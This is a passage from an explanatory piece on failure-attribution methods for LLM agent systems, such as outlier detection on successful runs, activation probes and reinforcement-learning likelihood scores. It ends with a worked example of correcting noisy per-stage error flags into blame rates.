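With 103 successful runs for training and calibration, OAT reached an F1 score of 0.44 on failures from the same benchmark, compared with 0.18 for GPT-5. A standard outlier detector that scored each step separately reached 0.41, so most of OAT's advantage over GPT-5 seems to come from having examples of normal steps rather than from modeling how a run develops. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* cautions that an unusual step didn't necessarily cause the failure.

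Operators will have most difficulty confirming which runs succeeded. The researchers used a language model to grade each run against a list of required claims, then checked every grade by hand. If an operator assumed that runs without complaints had succeeded, silent failures would enter the training set, and OAT would learn to treat the mistakes in them as normal.

SOAP learns from failed runs instead. A dozen are enough for the algorithm-generated part of Who&When. Accuracy there fell only from 47.6 to 43.4 percent when Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues cut their reference collection to a third. A synthetic collection that mixed successes and failures reached 46.6 percent, so the reference runs may not need outcome labels.

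The step labels used to choose SOAP's settings seem to matter more than the directions it learns from failed runs. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues replaced those directions with random ones and chose the settings again, the method still found the right step in 33.3 percent of the algorithm-generated runs, compared with 12.1 percent for picking a step at random. Much of SOAP's accuracy therefore doesn't depend on what it learned from failed runs. Using the labels to choose settings still worked better than using them to train a simple classifier, which found the right step in 43.9 percent of these runs and 20.7 percent of the hand-crafted ones, compared with 47.6 and 34.5 percent for SOAP.

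A classifier that reads a model's internal activations is called a probe. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on seven small open-weight models. The probe takes the activations *x* at the end of each step, standardizes them and computes a weighted sum, *w* · *x* + *b*. The step with the highest sum gets the blame. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe found the right step in 47.6 percent of the algorithm-generated runs and 28.6 percent of the hand-crafted runs, compared with 14.3 and 7.1 percent for the best prompt.

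Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about the faulty step that doesn't appear in their answers. To make use of it, they look for attention heads (the parts of a model that select which earlier text to use) that tend to focus on the faulty step. They then strengthen the connection from these heads to the ones that produce the answer, a technique they call grafting. This raised the Qwen model's own accuracy to 30.2 and 10.7 percent.

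The comparison is uneven because the probe was trained on labeled failures from the benchmark and the prompted model wasn't. The probe may have learned patterns in the labels as well as using knowledge already in the model. Large current models did as well or better with prompting alone. GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52.4 and 35.7 percent of the runs, and Claude Opus 5 in 50.8 and 35.7 percent. Probes are therefore most attractive to operators who can't send traces to an outside provider.

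A further method needs no labels for its scores. Reinforcement learning changes how likely a model is to take each action, and Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, use that change as a measure of progress. For an action *a* in situation *s*, the score is

*A*(*s*, *a*) = β · log( π(*a* | *s*) / π₀(*a* | *s*) ),

where π is the probability under the trained model, π₀ the probability under the version before training, and β a constant. A low score suggests that training made the action less likely because it tends to lead to worse results. Oh and colleagues report that the score comes close to the step accuracy of a method trained for attribution. They chose the best way of combining word-level scores separately for each task, which again takes some labels.

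| Method | What it learns from | Labels it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| OAT | About 100 successful runs | Verified outcomes for those runs |
| SOAP | A dozen or more past runs, usually failed ones | Faulty steps in about 25 runs, to choose settings |
| Probes and grafting | Failed runs | The faulty step in every training run |
| Oh and colleagues' score | A model before and after reinforcement learning | None for the score itself, some to choose how to combine scores |

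*StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more traditional method, training a small network on step labels. The network needs only 0.61 seconds for a short run, but it did poorly in Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' comparison, where it relied on labels from other collections.

An operator using these methods still has to find out which live runs failed. The methods can rank the steps of a failed run, but the operator needs the labeled sample to measure how often the top-ranked step caused the failure.

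### From flags to blame rates

Suppose the refund shop has set up its three checks. In March, people label the output of every stage in 600 random runs. They note which errors caused a failure and which a later stage repaired. For each failure, they blame one stage. In April, the shop applies the same checks to 10,000 new, unlabeled runs.

| | Planner | Executor | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| New errors that the check flagged in March | 64 of 80 | 27 of 30 | 6 of 12 |
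| Outputs without a new error that it flagged in March | 52 of 520 | 6 of 570 | 29 of 588 |
| Runs flagged in April | 20.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Corrected error rate in April | 14.3% | 5.3% | 2.4% |
| 95 percent interval | 10.5–18.1% | 4.1–6.6% | 0–6.6% |
| Errors that caused a failure in March | 52 of 80 | 24 of 30 | 12 of 12 |
| Blame rate in April | 9.3% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| 95 percent interval | 6.4–12.2% | 3.0–5.5% | 0–6.6% |

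For the planner, the sensitivity is 64 / 80 = 80 percent and the false alarm rate is 52 / 520 = 10 percent, so the corrected error rate is (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 14.3 percent. In March, 65 percent of the planner's errors caused a failure, which gives a blame rate of 9.3 percent of all runs. The intervals come from the variance formula, and the one for the blame rate also includes the uncertainty in the 65 percent.

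The raw flags rank the critic slightly above the executor. The correction reverses the order, but the critic's interval is so wide that either could be responsible for more failures. The planner's lead over both is larger than the uncertainty, so the shop should work on the planner first.

The reliability of a flag varies even more with the agent it blames. A flag on the executor is right about 83 percent of the time, one on the planner 57 percent and one on the critic 20 percent. A person should therefore confirm any flag on the critic before the shop acts on it.

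Running the checks on more refunds would hardly narrow the critic's interval. If the shop labeled 600 of the critic's April outputs instead, it would know the critic's error rate to within about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 4.2 from the corrected flags. For the executor, whose check is much better, the corrected flags are already more precise than 600 new labels would be. The shop could also roughly halve the width of the critic's interval, with the same number of labels, by cutting the false alarm rate of the critic's check from 4.9 to 1 percent.

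All of this assumes that the checks were as accurate in April as in March. If the shop changes the planner's model, it will need to label a new sample of plans, because a check that caught 80 percent of the old planner's errors may catch far fewer of the new one's.
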